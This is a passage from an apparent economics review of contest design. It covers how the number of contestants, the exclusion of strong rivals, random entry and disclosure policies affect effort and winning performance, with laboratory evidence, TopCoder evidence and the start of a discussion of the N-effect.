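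However, the general claim that two contestants are best doesn't follow, because the corrected formula often fails to describe an equilibrium. If five people apply and the best two compete, the formula makes a contestant with a value of 1 exert an effort of 1.13, which is more than the prize is worth. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* checks that the formula gives non-negative efforts that rise with ability, but not that contestants couldn't gain by exerting less. For a fixed prize, the paper concludes that the highest effort grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of applicants, and that total effort under the best shortlist grows in proportion to the number of applicants. Neither is possible when ability has an upper limit, because contestants would lose on average and would rather do nothing.

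The formula breaks down because weaker contestants learn more from being admitted. Someone near the top of the ability range expected to get in and learns almost nothing, while someone near the bottom can infer that most of the other applicants are weaker still. The weaker contestant may then be confident enough to exert more effort than a stronger one, which contradicts the assumption that effort rises with ability. To prevent this, v/J(v) must rise with v. For values of the form s^a, this holds exactly when a is at least as large as the number of applicants turned away. The formula therefore allows at most one rejection when values are uniform (a = 1), and none when a is below 1.

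The sponsor can avoid this problem by dividing the applicants at random into two equal groups and admitting the most able member of each. A finalist learns nothing about the other group from being admitted, so the ordinary equilibrium applies. Sun and colleagues cite a 2006 theorem by Moldovanu and Sela that, with linear costs and enough applicants, the expected best effort is higher in this two-person final than in a contest open to everyone.

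Suppose 20 people apply and their values are uniform on [0, 1]. If all of them compete, the mean winning performance is 0.475. If they are split into two groups of ten and only the best of each group compete, the mean rises to 0.587, although the top 9% of quantiles are slightly lower. The best of ten uniform draws has the same distribution as s^0.1, where s is uniform on [0, 1], so the two finalists are very similar even though the applicants are diverse, and entry discourages similar rivals most. If ten more people apply and the ablest of them becomes a third finalist, the mean winning performance falls to 0.560, even though there are now 30 applicants.

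The advice is different for a sponsor who wants to maximize total effort. In a symmetric contest with private values, linear costs and a lowest value of zero, expected total effort equals the expected second-highest value among the contestants. This follows from the revenue equivalence theorem of auction theory, since an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid gives the prize to the same person. Adding a contestant from the same population can't lower the second-highest value, so Moldovanu and Sela note that restricting the number of contestants never raises total effort. In the example, total effort is 0.905 when all 20 compete and 0.866 when only the two finalists do. Their statement applies to a sponsor who can't tell which contestants are more able. If the sponsor can tell, and admits only the two most able of three applicants, total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

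### When everyone knows who is strongest

Political incumbents and leading firms often know who their strongest rival is. Baye and colleagues show that when all the values are public, with v_1 > v_2 > v_3 and so on, only the two strongest contestants compete.

The second-strongest contestant never exerts more than v_2. The strongest could therefore win for certain with an effort just above v_2, and keep almost v_1 − v_2. In equilibrium the strongest expects exactly that payoff and the second-strongest expects zero. If G_1 and G_2 are the cdfs of their efforts, then

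v_1·G_2(x) − x = v_1 − v_2 and v_2·G_1(x) − x = 0.

The strongest contestant therefore chooses effort uniformly at random between 0 and v_2. The second-strongest exerts no effort with probability 1 − v_2/v_1, and otherwise also chooses uniformly between 0 and v_2. A third contestant who exerted effort x would win with probability at most x/v_2. If that contestant values the prize at less than v_2, their expected winnings would be less than x, so they stay out.

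Expected total effort is v_2/2 + v_2²/(2v_1), and the mean winning performance is v_2/2 + v_2²/(6v_1). Both rise with v_2 and fall with v_1. As the leader gets stronger, the second contestant more often makes no effort, while the leader's effort doesn't change.

The effect of a newcomer depends on where they rank. The table starts with two contestants whose values are 1 and 0.9.

| Newcomer's value | Total effort | Mean winning performance | Winner compared with the original contest |
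|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 0.855 | 0.585 | |
| 0.80 | 0.855 | 0.585 | Unchanged |
| 0.95 | 0.926 | 0.625 | Higher at every quantile |
| 1.10 | 0.955 | 0.652 | Higher at every quantile |
| 1.50 | 0.833 | 0.611 | Lowest 33% of quantiles fall, the rest rise |
| 4.00 | 0.625 | 0.542 | Lowest 69% of quantiles fall, the rest rise |

A newcomer who ranks third changes nothing, while one who ranks second always raises the winning performance at every quantile. A newcomer who becomes the leader raises it at every quantile only if the new lead isn't too large. In this example, the limit is a newcomer's value of 1.125. Total effort falls below its original level if the newcomer's value exceeds 1.41, and the mean winning performance falls below its original level if that value exceeds 1.96.

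### The exclusion principle

Removing a very strong contestant can increase effort, just as adding one can reduce it. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) point out that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible in campaign contributions, which unsuccessful lobbyists don't get back, may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the political favour most.

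Suppose, for example, that three lobbyists value winning at 4, 1 and 0.9. If all three may take part, the politician collects 0.625 on average. The lobbyist with a value of 1 contributes nothing three times out of four, and the one with a value of 0.9 never contributes. If the politician bars the strongest lobbyist, the remaining two are nearly equal. The expected total then rises to 0.855, and the expected highest contribution rises from 0.542 to 0.585. But no contribution can now exceed 0.9, whereas the highest contribution did so 12% of the time when all three could take part.

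Excluding the strongest contestant is harder to justify if the sponsor wants one excellent result. If the third contestant's value is 0.75 instead of 0.9, exclusion still raises total effort, from 0.625 to 0.656, but it lowers the mean winning performance from 0.542 to 0.469. However far ahead the strongest contestant is, excluding them helps only if the next two are close in ability. Total effort can rise only if v_3 is more than 62% of v_2, and the mean winning performance only if v_3 is more than 79% of v_2.

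A sponsor who can change the rules can do better by handicapping the strongest contestant than by excluding them. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, propose requiring the strongest contestant to beat everyone else by an announced margin smaller than v_1 − v_2. The strongest contestant then adds exactly that margin to whatever effort they would otherwise have chosen, and the other contestants behave as before. With values of 4 and 1 and a margin just below 3, expected total effort is about 3.6, and the highest effort lies between 3 and 4, compared with at most 1 without the handicap. Gale and Stegeman prove that a sponsor using the best such margin should never exclude the strongest contestant, but may benefit from excluding the second-strongest.

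The handicap works by taking away the surplus that the strongest contestant would otherwise have kept. It also lets a worse performance win. In the example, the weaker contestant gets the prize one time in eight, despite always performing worse. A politician may welcome this because it makes the favour look less like a sale, but the organiser of a design competition could find it hard to defend. The sponsor must also know the two highest values well, since too large a margin would drive the strongest contestant away.

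Private information also removes the reason to exclude contestants, because limiting their number never raises total effort if the sponsor can't tell them apart. Gale and Stegeman argue that if contestants come from visibly different populations, the sponsor may gain by putting some at a disadvantage but not by excluding them.

The exclusion principle can also fail when luck affects the result. In Fullerton and McAfee's research tournament, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all attempts, and any newcomer who takes part, however strong, raises total effort. If two rivals have values of 1 and 0.9, their total effort under that rule is 0.47, and a newcomer with a value of 4 raises the total to 0.85. In the all-pay contest, the same newcomer lowers it from 0.855 to 0.625. There, the newcomer never needs to exert more than 1 and averages only 0.5. In the tournament, no lead makes victory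 certain, so the newcomer keeps working and averages 0.67, which more than makes up for the effort the other two withdraw.

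## Uncertain numbers and the decision to enter

A designer who enters an open logo competition usually knows the prize and the deadline, but not how many others are working on entries. Potential entrants are all the people who could compete, and actual entrants are those who do. If entering takes money or effort and people decide without seeing one another's choices, a larger pool of potential entrants can lower every quantile of the winning performance, because each one becomes less likely to enter.

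### What taking part reveals about the field

A participant should expect a larger field than an outsider does, because any given person is more likely to take part when many people do. Let p_n be the probability that n people take part and μ the expected number. Suppose each of N potential entrants is equally likely to be among them. When n people take part, a given person is one of them with probability n/N. By Bayes' rule, a participant therefore believes that there are n contestants with probability

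(n/N)·p_n / (μ/N) = n·p_n/μ.

If a contest is equally likely to attract two or six people, the sponsor expects four. A participant expects five, because any given participant is more likely to be in the larger field. The participant's probability is 0.25 (2 × 0.5/4) for a field of two and 0.75 for a field of six.

If potential entrants take part independently, each with probability q, a participant's own entry gives them no information about how many others entered. The expected number of rivals is (N−1)q, and the formula only adds the participant, for an expected total of 1 + (N−1)q.

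A change that raises the average number of contestants can lower the number a participant expects. If a contest attracts either one or six people with equal odds, the sponsor expects 3.5 contestants and a participant expects 5.3. If the smaller field has three people instead of one, the sponsor's expectation rises to 4.5 but the participant's falls to 5, because a larger share of participants are now in the smaller field. Ryvkin and Drugov show that this can't happen if the new probability of n contestants, divided by the old one, never falls as n rises. Binomial and Poisson distributions meet this condition when participation becomes more likely.

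### Effort when the number is random

In a rank-order tournament with a known number of contestants, marginal cost equals b_n, the density of near-ties with the best rival. Contestants who don't know the number use the average of b_n over their beliefs:

c′(e) = Σ (n·p_n/μ)·b_n.

Here b_1 is zero, because a lone contestant wins without effort. Ryvkin and Drugov prove that effort rises with the expected number of rivals if the density of luck is increasing, and falls if the density is decreasing and no contestant can be alone. When a contestant might be alone, higher turnout makes that less likely, which raises effort. If the density has a single peak and the number of contestants is binomial or Poisson, effort has at most one peak as turnout grows.

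In a Tullock contest with a known number of contestants, individual effort falls as the number rises above two. The possibility of being the only contestant changes this result. In *Contests with a stochastic number of players*, Lim and Matros (2009) assume that each potential entrant takes part independently with the same probability. With more than two potential entrants, individual effort first rises and then falls as that probability increases. In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019) calculate equilibria for six potential entrants when r = 1. Effort is 17.1% of the prize at a participation probability of 0.23, rises to 19.9% at about 0.43, and falls to 16.6% at 0.77. According to Ryvkin and Drugov (2017), in *Tournaments*, Münster found that risk-averse contestants exert less effort than risk-neutral ones when participation is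 unlikely, but more when it is likely.

In Lim and Matros's model, total effort rises with both the participation probability and the number of potential entrants. Ryvkin and Drugov prove a more general result. Their conditions on the hazard rate and the cost curve determine whether total effort rises or falls with a known number of contestants, and the same conditions apply when the number is uncertain and larger fields become more likely. The result that total effort falls also requires that there are always at least two contestants.

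Uncertainty about the number of competitors also matters when the expected number stays the same. The table compares a contest with exactly four competitors to one that is equally likely to have two or six, assuming that effort e has a cost of e²/2.

| Luck | Total effort, four for certain | Expected total effort, two or six |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, r = 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Uniform, width 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
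| Exponential, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heavy-tailed, cdf x/(1+x) | 0.40 | 0.48 |

With Gumbel luck, total effort grows more and more slowly as contestants join, so the effort lost in the field of two exceeds the effort gained in the field of six. With the heavy-tailed luck, total effort falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the effort gained in the field of two exceeds the effort lost in the field of six. Ryvkin and Drugov prove that uncertainty never raises total effort if the logarithm of the density of luck is concave, and never lowers it if the logarithm is convex. Both results require at least two contestants.

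Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, proved the first such result for the Tullock contest. Total spending is lower when the number of contestants is uncertain than when it is fixed at the same mean, as long as somebody is sure to take part. They suggest this as one reason why lobbyists appear to spend much less than other theories predict. The condition is necessary, because a contest that is equally likely to attract nobody or two people produces an expected total effort of 0.25 when r = 1, whereas one with exactly one contestant produces none. Kahana and Klunover, in *A note on Poisson contests*, reach the same conclusion when the number of contestants follows a Poisson distribution, which allows an empty contest, if the expected number is at least two and returns to effort don't increase.

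### Whether to announce the number

A sponsor who knows the number of entrants can disclose it before they choose their effort. Ryvkin and Drugov find that, if the sponsor commits in advance to disclosing or concealing the number, the policy that produces more effort depends on c‴, the third derivative of the cost of effort. Disclosure lets contestants respond to the marginal benefit of effort at the actual field size, which may be higher or lower than the average they would otherwise use. If marginal cost is convex (c‴ > 0), they raise their effort less when the benefit is above average than they cut it when the benefit is below, so concealing the number produces more effort. The reverse holds if marginal cost is concave (c‴ < 0). The policy makes no difference if costs are quadratic or if b_n is the same for every possible field size.

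These effects can be small. In a contest with Gumbel luck, r = 1 and either two or six competitors, a cost function of e³/3 gives expected total effort of 1.633 if the sponsor conceals the number of competitors and 1.618 if the sponsor reveals it. With a cost function of (2/3)e^(3/2), expected total effort is 0.111 with concealment and 0.120 with disclosure.

Disclosing the number of contestants doesn't change expected total effort in a Tullock contest with linear costs, because effort there is the same as in a tournament with quadratic costs. According to Boosey and colleagues, Fu, Jiao and Lu showed in 2011 that this neutrality is special to the Tullock form. Suppose costs are linear and a contestant's chance of winning is g(e) divided by the sum of all contestants' g(e). Contestants who don't know the number of competitors then choose e so that g(e)/g′(e) equals the average of (n−1)/n².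 Disclosure therefore raises expected effort if g/g′ is concave and lowers it if g/g′ is convex. It has no effect in the Tullock contest because g/g′ is e/r, which is linear.

Concealment tends to fail when the sponsor hasn't committed to it in advance. Lim and Matros find that a sponsor who decides after seeing the number of contestants always reveals it. Individual effort is highest when contestants know there are two of them, so a sponsor with two contestants gains by disclosing the number. Contestants can then infer from silence that there aren't two, which gives a sponsor with three a reason to disclose, and so on.

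Similar rules apply in contests without luck. *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry* (Chen, Jiang and Knyazev, 2015) shows that the sponsor prefers concealment if effort costs are convex and disclosure if they are concave. The result doesn't extend to contestants with different probabilities of taking part. All these comparisons concern total effort. Chen's *Disclosure policies in research contests with stochastic entry* shows that disclosure can change the expected winning performance even when it doesn't change expected total effort.

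### Paying to enter a contest without luck

When people decide whether to enter, the probability of participating is no longer fixed. Suppose N equal potential entrants each decide whether to pay an entry cost k, between 0 and 1, to compete in an all-pay contest for a prize of 1. An effort of x costs x, and entrants don't see how many others have entered.

In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone enters with the same probability q. If everyone always entered, their efforts would use up the full value of the prize and leave nothing to cover the entry cost k. If nobody entered, one person could enter and win the prize by paying only k. So q lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the expected payoff from entering must be zero, the same as from staying out.

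Let F be the cdf of one potential entrant's performance, counting no entry as zero. An entrant with effort x wins if each of the other N − 1 people has either stayed out or performed below x. Setting the expected payoff to zero gives

F(x)^(N−1) = k + x, for x between 0 and 1 − k.

An entrant who exerts almost no effort wins only if everyone else stays out. At x = 0 the equation therefore becomes

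(1 − q)^(N−1) = k.

The winning performance has the cdf F(x)^N, or

(k + x)^(N/(N−1)).

The exponent falls as N grows, and k + x is below 1 except at the top of the range, so each additional potential entrant raises this cdf. Every quantile of the winning performance therefore falls, except the top one and those already at zero. The same conclusion holds for a general effort cost c(x), because c(x) replaces x in the formula.

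The table shows the equilibrium when k = 0.25. The last column gives the mean when entrants learn the number before choosing their effort.

| Potential entrants | Chance that each enters | Expected entrants | Chance that nobody enters | Expected total effort | Mean winner, number concealed | Mean winner, number disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.50 | 0.0625 | 0.563 | 0.422 | 0.375 |
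| 3 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.363 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 1.48 | 0.157 | 0.472 | 0.338 | 0.305 |
| Limit of a very large pool | 0 | 1.39 | 0.250 | 0.403 | 0.281 | 0.256 |

A third potential entrant leaves the expected number of entrants at 1.5 but makes the actual number less predictable. The chance that nobody enters is about 6% with two potential entrants and 12.5% with three, and the chance that all three enter is also 12.5%. The best performance among an entrant's rivals still has the cdf k + x, however many potential entrants there are, so the winning performance falls for the same reason as with a known number of equal rivals.

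Disclosing the number of entrants doesn't change entry here, because an entrant makes a profit only when alone, and disclosure doesn't affect the chance of that. Expected total effort is also the same either way. But a lone entrant who knows there are no rivals exerts no effort, while one who doesn't know still does, so concealment gives the sponsor a better winning performance on average. In laboratory Tullock contests, Boosey and colleagues found that disclosure sometimes changes total effort, although their theory predicts no effect.

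### Coordination, order of entry and ability

The decline depends on people deciding separately and in the same way. Levin and Smith (1994), writing about auctions, argue that random entry is the natural assumption for identical bidders. In earlier models, exactly n bidders entered and the rest stayed out, with no explanation of how they sorted themselves into the two groups. With random entry, turnout is sometimes too large, sometimes too small and occasionally zero, a pattern Levin and Smith say is common in practice.

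If people can coordinate, more potential entrants need not lower the mean winning performance. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2015), in *Contests with endogenous entry*, point out that there are always equilibria in which some potential entrants never take part. Suppose two of four people each enter with probability 0.75, as they would if they were the only two. A third who entered with effort x would win with probability (0.25 + x)², which is less than the total cost of 0.25 + x unless x is 0.75. So the others stay out, and the mean winning performance remains 0.422. This requires everyone to know which two are active.

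Sequential entry removes the uncertainty if each person sees who has already entered and everyone chooses effort after entry ends. In the all-pay contest, this is worse for the sponsor than random entry. A second entrant would compete away the whole prize and lose k, so only the first person enters, winning with no effort. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and linear costs, n known entrants each earn 1/n² before the cost of entry. If that cost is 0.1, three people enter and a fourth stays out because 1/16 wouldn't cover it, so adding more potential entrants doesn't change the outcome.

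Under simultaneous entry, an additional potential entrant can lower winning performance even when luck affects the outcome. Suppose performance is effort multiplied by luck with the cdf exp(−1/x), which gives a Tullock contest with r = 1, and k is again 0.25. Two potential entrants can both enter for certain and exert effort of 0.25 each. With three, each enters with probability 0.70 and exerts 0.21 after entering. The median winning performance falls from 0.72 to 0.61, and every other quantile falls too. If the number of contestants were known, a third would raise every quantile. The results differ because two entrants already make no expected profit after the entry cost. If k were 0.1, all three would enter for certain, and winning performance would rise.

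Differences in ability can reverse the result even without luck. Suppose each potential entrant has a private value for the prize, uniform between 0 and 1, and the entry cost is k. Only people with values above some cutoff v enter. Someone exactly at the cutoff exerts no effort and wins if everyone else has a lower value, so v·v^(N−1) = k. The chance that nobody enters is v^N, which is therefore k for any N. Entrants exert enough effort to make the winning performance at the u quantile

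((N−1)/N)·(u − k), for u above k.

This rises with the number of potential entrants at every such quantile. When k = 0.25, the mean winning performance is 0.141 with two potential entrants, 0.188 with three and 0.211 with four. It approaches 0.281 in a very large pool, the same limit as with equal rivals whose value is 1, because only people with values close to 1 then enter. People with values below the cutoff stay out and those with values above it enter, which coordinates entry in a way that equal rivals can't.

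### Caps, fees and subsidies

When rivals are equal, the simplest remedy is to cap the number invited. In the all-pay example, inviting only two of the four potential entrants raises the mean winning performance from 0.338 to 0.422 and cuts the chance of an empty contest from 16% to 6%. Inviting only one would be a mistake, because that person would enter and exert no effort.

Fu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about total effort for a sponsor who can also choose the rules. When entry is random, entrants expect no profit, so the value of their effort can't exceed the prize money paid out minus the entry costs. With linear effort costs, this limit is highest when the sponsor invites exactly two people. The all-pay contest reaches the limit for any pool of invitees, so no other rule would produce more total effort in a symmetric equilibrium.

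With convex costs, a given total effort costs less when more people share it, so the best number to invite is larger. Fu and colleagues give an example with a prize of 10 and an entry cost of 1.1. The sponsor should invite three people if effort x costs x^1.5, and seven if it costs x³. In the x³ case, six people would produce almost as much total effort as seven (4.965 versus 4.966). A sponsor of an all-pay contest who cares only about the best performance should still invite two people, because the shape of the cost curve doesn't affect the best number in that case.

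Less accurate judging can also encourage entry. In a Tullock contest, a higher r makes winning depend more on effort but leaves contestants less profit to cover the cost of entering. With three potential entrants, a prize of 1 and a cost of x² for effort x, total effort is highest at r = 3 if entry is free. If entry costs 0.1, the effort-maximising r falls to 2.1, the highest value at which all three still enter for certain.

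An entry fee that the sponsor keeps works like a higher k and lowers the winning performance at every quantile. A fee that goes into the prize also discourages entry, but it gives entrants a larger prize to compete for. In the all-pay contest with two potential entrants and k = 0.25, charging each entrant 0.2 and adding it to the prize raises the highest effort from 0.75 to 0.875 and the mean winning performance from 0.422 to 0.433. But the chance that nobody enters also rises, from 6% to 14%, and expected total effort falls slightly.

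A subsidy does the opposite. If the sponsor limits the contest to two people and pays both entry costs out of the same budget of 1, the prize falls to 0.5 and both can enter for certain. The mean winning performance falls to 0.333, but a sponsor who needs a performance of only 0.2 gets it 84% of the time, compared with 80% without the subsidy.

Fu and Lu (2010) study the choice between fees and subsidies when potential entrants arrive in sequence and see who has already entered. The sponsor has a fixed budget and wants to maximize total effort. The best contest attracts exactly two contestants and leaves them no surplus. Whether the sponsor should charge or pay them depends on the entry cost.

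## Evidence from laboratories, software contests and science

Most experiments and field studies find that individual effort or performance falls on average when a contest gains competitors. Some also confirm that the response depends on how luck is distributed and on a contestant's ability. There is much less evidence on winning performance. Researchers have usually compared average contestants, and the largest study to record the best result in each contest estimated only how the average best result changed.

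### More effort than theory predicts

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter sets the number of contestants. Effort is usually money that students spend from an initial endowment to improve their chance of a prize, so the experimenter observes it exactly. Outside the laboratory, contestants often choose which contests to enter, and researchers seldom observe effort.

The main difficulty with the laboratory evidence is that students spend more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed the literature and found a median overspending rate of 72%. If everyone in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and linear costs overspends at that rate, two contestants spend 86% of the prize between them and three spend 115%, so adding a third contestant turns an average profit into an average loss.

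Rank-order tournaments seem to follow the theory more closely than all-pay contests, in which most experimenters have found that total spending far exceeds the value of the prize. In their 2015 paper on programming contests, Boudreau and colleagues trace the tournament finding to a 1987 experiment by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, in which average effort was generally close to the prediction but individual efforts varied widely.

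Overspending distorts the proportional effect of an extra competitor only if its rate varies with the size of the contest. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* tests groups of two, four and nine. In equilibrium with r = 1, each contestant would spend 25%, 19% and 10% of the prize, and the total would rise from 50% to 75% and 89%. The participants overspent. Models in which people make random errors fitted their choices well, and behaviour was less rational in larger groups. Such errors tend to hide the discouragement effect, because a contestant who picks a random amount between zero and the value of the prize spends half the prize on average, however many rivals there are.

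Sheremeta's other main finding is that identical contestants behave very differently, which affects how the highest effort changes as contestants are added. If efforts in a Tullock contest are uniformly distributed between zero and twice the equilibrium level, adding a third contestant lowers average effort from 0.25 to 0.22 of the prize. The mean highest effort stays at 0.33, because the newcomer may exert unusually high effort. If everyone chose the equilibrium effort, the highest effort would fall along with the average. An experimenter who reports only average effort can't distinguish these cases.

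### Luck and risk

In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues (2020) tested whether the distribution of luck determines how individual effort responds to an additional rival, using both laboratory and field evidence. They could impose the features of the theory directly in the laboratory, but had to infer the relevant prediction for the field from biological and economic models.

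Both experiments largely supported the theory that effort rises with group size when good luck is common and falls when it is rare. This is the most direct evidence that the discouragement effect isn't universal. But it concerns individual effort, and we can't tell from a fall in effort alone whether the winning performance fell too.

More rivals also seem to encourage risk-taking. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) let subjects in tournaments choose how much risk to take, and found that they took significantly less when there were fewer contestants. This agrees with the models in which contestants choose a whole distribution of performance, but the reason may be different, since fewer than 10% of subjects in the most competitive tournament played the optimal strategy in the first rounds. Most used a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was never worse and sometimes better,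 and those subjects took more risk as the game went on.

Imitation explains part of this. The previous winner's choice strongly affected how much risk the others took in the next round, and subjects became more cautious when the researchers stopped showing them the winners' choices. If people who take big risks are more likely to win large contests, others could copy them and take too much risk, even when they would do better by playing safe. A sponsor would then see more variable performances even if contestants weren't doing the equilibrium reasoning that normally explains them.

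### Letting students decide whether to enter

Boosey and colleagues divided 216 students at Florida State University into 36 fixed groups of six. In each of 41 rounds, a student could take a sure payment or enter a Tullock contest with r = 1 for a prize of 120 points. The sure payment was 6 points in half of the groups and 48 in the others. Before choosing their effort, entrants in half of the groups at each payment level learned how many people had entered.

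Students entered less often when the sure payment was higher, but the difference was smaller than predicted. In equilibrium, 77% would enter with the low payment and 23% with the high one. In rounds 26 to 40, when behaviour had settled, the rates were 57% and 37% in groups that learned the number of entrants, and 48% and 36% in groups that did not.

The table shows effort in the groups that learned the number, calculated from the overspending rates that Boosey and colleagues report for those rounds.

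| Entrants | Predicted effort of each | Predicted total | Effort of each, low payment | Total, low payment | Effort of each, high payment | Total, high payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 46 | 92 | 68 | 135 |
| 3 | 27 | 80 | 39 | 117 | 47 | 140 |
| 5 | 19 | 96 | 29 | 145 | 29 | 144 |

With the low payment, students overspent by about half in contests of every size, so total effort rose with the number of entrants in almost the same proportion as predicted. With the high payment, pairs overspent by 125% and groups of five by only about 50%, so total effort hardly changed. In theory the payment shouldn't affect effort after entry, because entrants have already given it up. Boosey and colleagues attribute the difference to a desire to win combined with regret. Someone who has turned down 48 points may fight hard to justify that decision against one rival, but has little hope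 of justifying it against four.

These comparisons are less reliable than those in an experiment with assigned group sizes. The students chose whether to enter, so groups that often had five entrants may have contained keener competitors. With the low payment, the decline in individual effort was also not statistically significant.

The experimenters did assign whether entrants learned how many had entered. With the high payment, a group of six spent a total of about 102 points per round when entrants learned the number and 62 when they didn't, compared with a predicted 29 in both cases. Entrants who knew they were alone spent nothing in 34 of 35 cases, but when two or more entrants knew their number, they overspent by more than enough to offset this. With the low payment, disclosure made no significant difference. A sponsor who expects few entrants may therefore get more total effort by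 announcing the number of contestants, though not necessarily a higher best effort.

### Average and best scores in software contests

The largest body of field evidence comes from TopCoder, a platform on which programmers compete to write software. In its regular algorithm contests, several hundred people log in at once and have 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divides them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who compete mainly against each other. An automatic system scores the solutions, giving points only to correct ones and more points to those submitted sooner.

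Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compared rooms of competitors that worked on the same problem. Their data cover 645 problems between 2001 and 2007, and each of the 9,661 observations is one room's results on one problem. Room sizes varied because the number of registrants rarely divided evenly and some failed to appear. Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 competitors.

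Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, so going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by about 23 points, or 8% of the mean. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points per additional competitor, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a gain of about 2. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that larger rooms produced better or worse winning scores overall.

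The results differed between types of problem. TopCoder classifies its problems by 16 domains, such as geometry or sorting. Problems in a single domain often have a standard solution method. In one such problem, competitors had to work out how many overlapping playing cards it takes to reach a given distance past a table's edge, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another problem, about basketball strategy, combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests.

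| Change per additional competitor | All problems | One domain | Several domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Larger rooms clearly had lower best scores on problems in one domain. The estimate for problems in several domains is a gain of 2.2 points, and the difference between the two types is statistically significant. But Boudreau and colleagues don't test whether the gain differs from zero. If the estimates for the two types are roughly independent, the published standard errors imply a 95% interval for the gain from about −1.6 to +5.9 points. The evidence that uncertainty makes entry less harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence that entry raises the best score on uncertain problems.

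The number of domains is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because problems that combine several domains may simply be harder. Scores varied more on these problems, as one would expect if luck mattered more. The top-rated programmer in a room was also less likely to win with each additional domain, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Mean or whole distribution?

Boudreau and colleagues estimated how an extra competitor changed individual scores at several quantiles. The median fell by 1.7 points, the 75th percentile by 5.1 and the 90th by 9.4. For the best score in the room, they estimated only the change in the mean, so none of these estimates establishes whether the best score rose or fell at every quantile.

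Estimates for individual scores provide little information about the winner unless they extend very far into the upper tail. If 18 equally able programmers perform independently, the best of them exceeds the 90th percentile of individual scores 85% of the time. The winner's median score is at about the 96th percentile of individual scores, and the winner's 0.9 quantile is above the 99th. So even the estimate at the 90th percentile mostly concerns unusually poor winning performances. An estimate of the mean could easily miss a crossing of the winner's cdfs, which many of the models predict.

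The decline in average scores probably reflects less effort. The estimated decline was almost the same in scores recorded at the end of the 75 minutes, before programmers could examine their rivals' code and gain points by finding an error, which wipes out the rival's score for that problem. The decline therefore probably isn't due to larger rooms having more people looking for errors. Since everyone had the same 75 minutes, any change in effort was a change in concentration, which the researchers couldn't observe.

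A more serious concern is that the larger rooms may have contained weaker programmers. The estimated fall in the average score shrank from 9.2 points to 5.1 when the researchers controlled for the competitors' average rating. If room size had been unrelated to ability, this adjustment should have made little difference. Until 2003 TopCoder tried several ways of assigning people to rooms, including by rating, and it assigned them at random only from 2004.

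### Which programmers work harder

Boudreau and colleagues (2015) used only contests from 2005 to 2007, when competitors were assigned to rooms at random. Their data cover 14,042 individual results from 2,775 programmers in 755 rooms, all with cash prizes. TopCoder opened the fewest rooms that could hold everyone, so the size of a room depended on the remainder after dividing the number of people registered by 20, and on how many of them didn't take part. The researchers found no significant relationship between the number of competitors in a room and their ability.

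They then estimated how a programmer's score changes with the number of competitors at each level of ability, without imposing the theory's predictions on the data. With 19 competitors in a room instead of 17, the weakest programmers scored about the same, those in the middle scored lower and the very best scored higher. The same pattern appeared in 12 of the 15 possible comparisons between room sizes. The three exceptions all started from 18 or 19 competitors, and their estimated changes were close to zero.

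Only about 5% of the results came from programmers able enough to respond positively to more competitors, which explains why the average fell. These programmers matter much more for the winning performance, because a random room of 18 includes at least one of them about 60% of the time. In those rooms, the strongest competitor tends to work harder when the field grows, while in the other 40% everyone either eases off or doesn't respond. This could raise the upper quantiles of the winning performance and reduce the lower ones, although the extra competitor also gives every room another chance of a good result.

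The fall at the 90th percentile of individual scores in the 2011 study is consistent with this finding. Under the theory of private abilities, people who are good but unlikely to win react more than average programmers do. A high score also doesn't always reflect high ability, because average programmers sometimes score unusually well.

Boudreau and colleagues fitted Moldovanu and Sela's model to the data to predict the effects of other contest sizes. In their simulation, increasing the field from 14 to 25 competitors lowers the mean score by 41 points and raises the maximum by 386, or about 35 points per added competitor. The 2011 study of actual best scores found no comparable increase. It scored each problem separately, while the later study added up the scores on three problems, but tripling the upper end of the 2011 confidence interval to account for this still gives only about 6 points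 per competitor.

The simulated gain probably depends heavily on an assumption about the most able programmers. Ability runs from 0 to just below 1, and the model assumes that the cost of scoring a point is proportional to the square of one minus ability. The cost for a programmer with ability 0.99 is therefore 1% of the cost for one with ability 0.9. Few observations come from people near the top of the range, so the data can't test this assumption well. The simulation also includes contests with more competitors than the 15 to 20 in the actual rooms.

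These contests weren't strictly winner-take-all either. Each room had two cash prizes, and programmers also cared about their public ratings, which employers use in hiring. In the fitted model, second place was worth 83% as much as first, and tenth place was worth 37%. Because lower ranks were also valuable, an extra rival may discourage an average programmer less than in a contest for one prize. The earlier study found a similar decline in contests without cash, so status and career benefits seem to matter at least as much as the money.

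### The N-effect

In *The N-Effect*, the psychologists Garcia and Tor (2009) propose a different reason why larger contests might discourage effort. They argue that people are motivated by comparing themselves with particular rivals, and that this comparison becomes harder and less informative in a crowd. If so, knowing that there are many competitors should reduce motivation, even if the chance of success stays the same. Garcia and Tor report five studies.

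| Study | Participants | Size of the field | Prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college entrance test | 50 states | Average number of test-takers per venue | None | Correlation with scores −0.68, or −0.35 with controls |
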